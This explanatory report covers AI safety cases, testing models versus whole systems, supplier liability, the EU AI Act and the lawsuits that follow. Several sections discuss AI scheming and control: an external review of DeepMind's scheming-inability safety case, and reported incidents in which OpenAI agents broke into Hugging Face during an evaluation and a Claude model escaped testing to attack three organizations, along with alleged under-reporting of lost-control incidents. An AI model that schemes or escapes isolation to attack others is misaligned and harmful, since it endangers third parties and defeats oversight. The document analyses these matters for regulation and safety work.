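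| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never refunds an order twice | Inspection and tests of the payment tool's code | The tool rejects any order on its list, whatever the model proposes | Staff may still make refunds in the accounting program |
| No customer receives a stranger's data | Inspection of the search step, and attempted attacks | The models cannot reveal data they never receive | Somebody may forge a sender's address |
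| Other wrong refunds cost less than $1,000 a month | No wrong refund in 3,000 realistic test claims | The rate is probably below 0.1%, or ten refunds a month | Claims after Christmas may differ from the test claims |
| The shop will notice if the assistant gets worse | A daily regression test, and a weekly check of paid claims | A change in the model should show up within days | The stored claims may not cover the change |

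The third claim has little room for error. Ten wrong refunds would cost $640. If one test claim had failed, the upper bound would have risen to about 0.158%, or $1,011 a month, and the evidence would no longer have supported the third claim.

Safety engineers call an objection that could overturn the argument a "defeater". The shop has to answer each one or explain why it accepts the remaining risk. It could answer the first by removing the refund function from the accounting program.

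### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a far more ambitious safety case, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and cited the model's poor results on tests of these abilities.

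*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the case for about one day a week over three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. They struggled most to work out which system the case covered. The case didn't specify whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its harness, memory, tools and filters. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers wanted a model of these surroundings and suggested the control structure from STPA as one option.

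This gap weakened the evidence. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities those tasks tested when deployed, where it might have other tools and more context.

The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth. In 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had hidden anything. Their second example is less convincing because Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012, caused by faulty trading software, fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, so they are better evidence of how much damage one approved change can do than of whether a deliberate saboteur could escape notice.

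The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve a release or meant it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for releases. Their review took about four person-months, which is a lot of work for a model that its developer may soon replace. DeepMind did not state in the case how long the conclusion would remain valid.

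### Can software combine claims about components?

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes keeping safety cases up to date automatically. Each component carries machine-readable assertions that record a property, its measured value, how and in what context it was measured, and a hash of the component. A "composition calculus" combines these assertions. Propagation updates an assertion when a component changes, aggregation merges assertions about parallel components, and dependency makes one assertion valid only if others are. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the assertions that depend on that component.

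In Zhao's main example, a chatbot's library has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95 and gains 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The calculus takes the weighted average:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92.

That is correct for the library but not necessarily for the answers. If half of all questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents behind the answers is 0.875. Another of Zhao's rules gives two combined models the lower of their two scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but if the system works only when both models are right, 0.6 is the best possible result. The worst is 0.4, which happens when the models never fail on the same input.

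Zhao chose these rules for illustration and allows for others. The right rule depends on how the components interact, which can't be determined from their separate scores. Zhao's record-keeping is more promising than these rules. In the example, monitoring finds that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and the software alerts the engineers and restores the previous version. The hashes would also show which evidence an update had made obsolete. The audits found that a shop that rents its model online usually can't get such a hash.

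### What tests of the model alone are good for

Testing whole systems is gaining official support. NIST's (2025) ARIA program tests applications rather than models alone, and in August 2026 NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. But a system can't be tested until it is built. A developer can test a model earlier and more cheaply, and thousands of customers can then use the results.

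Such tests also let buyers compare models under equal conditions. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), two models in the same harness both completed 97.2% of ordinary programming tasks, but the success rates of attacks against them differed by 39.3 percentage points. Testing a model can also reveal a fault that appears in every harness, such as miscounting days, before anyone builds a product around the model.

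The strongest reason for testing models alone is that safeguards sometimes fail. Suppose a filter stops all but one in 1,000 dangerous actions. Model A attempts such an action in half of its runs, and model B in one run out of 20. In 3,000 runs of the complete system, an average of 1.5 dangerous actions would get through with A and 0.15 with B. There is about a 22% chance that none would get through with A, so a clean system test could easily miss the difference between the models. A hundred runs without the filter would show about 50 attempts by A and five by B. If a bad update later disabled the filter, about ten times as many dangerous actions would get through with A as with B.

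OpenAI had a similar reason for running ExploitGym without its usual safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a capable model tested this way needs better isolation than the finished product.

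## Who is responsible for a system built from several suppliers' parts

The shop can't test the refund assistant properly without help, because it makes few of the parts. Suppose one company trains the reader model, another runs it on its servers, a third sells the harness, and the shop puts the product to use:

| Company | What it controls | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and refusals | The shop's tools, rules and refunds |
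| Host | The servers, and which version of the model answers | What the shop does with an answer |
| Harness company | The stages and the connections between them | The model's training data, the shop's accounts |
| Shop | The refund policy, the databases and the clerk | Whether the host has changed the model |

The host switches to a newer version of the reader model. The old version wrote "other" when a customer's reason was unclear, but the new one leaves the field blank. The harness company's code treats a blank as the first item on its list, which is "arrived broken". Within a week the shop pays 400 refunds it does not owe, at $64 each, for a total of $25,600.

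Each supplier can argue that it did its job. The developer's new version is more accurate, the host supplied the model it advertised, and the harness company's code handled every record the old version produced. The shop's chance of recovering its money depends mainly on its contracts, which often limit the suppliers' liability.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) names foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers as key actors. The host does not clearly fit any of these roles.

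The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for AI systems built with them. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the law firm CMS, points out that a model and a system can have different providers, with duties at both levels. Here the developer is the model's provider, the harness company is probably the system's provider, and the shop is the deployer, the Act's term for an organization that uses a system. If the shop had commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own name, the shop could be the system's provider.

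Article 53 requires the developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The minimum information, listed in the European Union's *Annex XII* (2024), includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, how it interacts with outside software, and the format of its inputs and outputs. It doesn't include error rates or safety test results. "Format" here means something like text or images, so a developer could supply everything on the list without mentioning the blank field.

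Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test these models, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

The strictest rules for systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, which according to the National Law Review include systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Refunds are not on the list, so neither the harness company nor the shop has to put the assistant through a formal safety assessment. The harness company probably still has to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, and the shop has to help its clerk learn about AI.

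That could change if the shop adapted the assistant to decide which customers may pay in installments, because this involves assessing their credit. Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended in July 2026, gives three ways for a company to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk.
- It substantially modifies such a system.
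- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The shop would fall under the third and take on all the provider's duties. The harness company would no longer be that system's provider but would have to help the shop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the harness company can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

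Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to suppliers of AI models and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless those tools are general-purpose models.

According to CMS, European Commission guidance from July 2025 says that a company that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by retraining it, becomes its provider only in some cases. The rough threshold is using a third of the compute that went into training the original model, which few companies would approach.

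Many of these duties do not apply yet:

| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Model providers must inform companies that build on their models | August 2, 2025 |
| Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce it | August 2, 2025 |
| The Commission can investigate and fine model providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
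| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. Article 25 is in the postponed part, so in December 2026 the Act does not yet require anyone to sign a supplier agreement, although the developer has to document its model.

### Does conformity assessment cover a system made of tested parts?

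A provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling a high-risk system. The provider must assess the system as a whole, but the Act gives no method for combining evidence about parts that were tested separately.

The requirements apply to the finished system. Its provider must document which outside tools it used, how it integrated them, and how the software components feed into each other. The system must also withstand faults that arise inside it or from its interaction with people and other systems. A provider that submitted only the developer's test results would not meet these requirements.

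The Act does not specify how many tests of the whole system are enough, or how far good evidence about a component can reduce that number. Technical standards could fill this gap, but they are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, so without standards it would also have to devise the method.

A provider also has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which includes an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements. The host's switch to a new reader model could be such a change, but the provider can't reassess the system if it doesn't know about the switch. Its supplier agreement could require notice of every new version.

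Most systems on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply will remain exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union's amendments do not settle whether replacing a model counts as such a change. A company might therefore keep an old model to preserve its exemption, even if a newer one were safer.

Supervision is divided as well. If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both. Otherwise, it supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the system. In the shop's case, an official who examined only the model or only the harness could miss the blank field, just as the companies did.

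### Liability for defective components

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm and does not compensate people who suffer it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) provides compensation for some kinds of harm. It covers products marketed after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

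Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian. One company trained its camera model, another wrote the software that plans its route, and a third assembled and sold it:

| Cause of the accident | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| The camera model is defective and misses pedestrians | The assembler and the model's maker |
| The camera model and the planner both meet their specifications, but the planner needs faster warnings than the model sends | The assembler |
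| The assembler sends the robot a faulty software update | The assembler |
| Another company substantially modifies the robot without the assembler's involvement and resells it with a new defect | The company that modified it |

In the first case, each company is liable for the full amount. A pedestrian with €50,000 in damages can claim all of it from whichever company is easier to sue, and the two companies can then argue about how to split it. A component maker can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the assembler's instructions.

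The second case resembles the double refund. The robot as a whole was less safe than people are entitled to expect, so the pedestrian does not have to find a broken component. A court can order companies to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the robot was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

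The directive excludes free, open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such a model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. This gives the company a reason to test a free model carefully, since it may have to pay all the compensation itself.

The shop cannot recover its $25,600 under the directive, because only individuals can claim, not companies, and purely financial losses are not covered. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A customer whose address the assistant sent to a stranger could not claim for the breach of privacy alone, though she might have a claim under data protection law.

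### Recalling the whole driving system

US vehicle law also allows a regulator to act on the finished product. When Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones, NHTSA's recall letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), identified the recalled product as Waymo's "5th Generation ADS" (automated driving system). Waymo had to correct the cars' behavior, whichever part of the software was at fault.

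Waymo develops the driving system and operates the cars, so a dispute like the one between the shop and its suppliers was unlikely. The law also covers separate items of equipment, so the regulator can seek a recall of a faulty airbag that one supplier has sold to several carmakers. But recalls happen only after someone has found a defect. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need government approval of each design before selling it.

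### Does the research exemption cover agents that leave a test?

The first major dispute over the AI Act's model rules concerns agents that were not part of any product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. The AI Office had requested information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

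The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this timing to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

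The companies' best defense is that the incidents happened during research. The EU AI Act excludes testing and development before a system goes on the market, according to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before release. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, so OpenAI could argue the Act did not apply to those agents.

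The Commission has several possible answers:

- **Some agents ran on a public model.** If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU in July, the exclusion for unreleased models would not fit. However, this argument covers only about one agent in 20.
- **The duty to assess risk includes development.** Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could reply that this duty covers only models that reach the market.
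- **Internal use can count as being on the market.** The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. But the model would still have to be part of a system that the company had put into service, and an evaluation may not qualify.

A fourth, weaker argument is that the agents' activity on Hugging Face's servers was "testing in real world conditions", which the research exclusion does not cover. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside.

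If the exemption covers escapes, the Act may not apply to companies when they run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards. If it does not, companies might run fewer tests with safeguards off, even though such tests show what a model can do. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by exempting the experiment but regulating its isolation. Researchers could then test any ability, provided the agents could not reach other people's computers. The Commission, and eventually the courts, will have to decide how much of this the current text allows.

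### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under two general laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. The case does not depend on whether a model was on the market.

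*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". He therefore blames the combination of the models and the testing environment. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, alleging in the complaint that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly.

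OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and it wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion.

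General laws like these can cover conduct that lawmakers did not anticipate. But they give a company little advance guidance on how well it must isolate a test, and a judge who orders changes may have to work out the technical details during the case.

### Should the law start with models or with their uses?

The practical case for regulating models is that few companies train the most capable ones, while many thousands build products with them. A regulator can deal with those few companies before the products exist, and fixing a model can benefit every customer. The models in the simulated bank, for example, often got the 14-day withdrawal rule wrong whichever harness they ran in, and a company that rents a model can't retrain it. With open-weight models, the developer may be the last company a regulator can reach before others copy the weights.

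The opposing argument is that harm depends on how a system is used. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, gives the example of a hiring system that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. He attributes this to past hiring decisions and a lack of meaningful oversight, not to a technical failure. He also observes that a multinational with its own lawyers and auditors falls into the same risk class as a small recruitment platform that can barely supervise its software. The blank-field example supports his argument, because an inspector could study the reader model for months without learning how the harness company's code handles a blank field.

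The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, so Terren overstates the Act's focus on models when he calls it its primary concern. Deployers of high-risk systems must appoint trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and must stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. But the postponement has made his description more accurate, since the model duties now apply and most of the high-risk duties are at least a year away.

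A newer EU rule combines the two approaches. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned companies from marketing AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to do this, and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter the outputs or restrict who uses the system, as long as the result is adequate. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such images.

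This approach suits a harm that lawmakers can describe precisely in advance. They could not have written a similar rule about the blank field, because nobody knew it mattered until the shop had paid the refunds.
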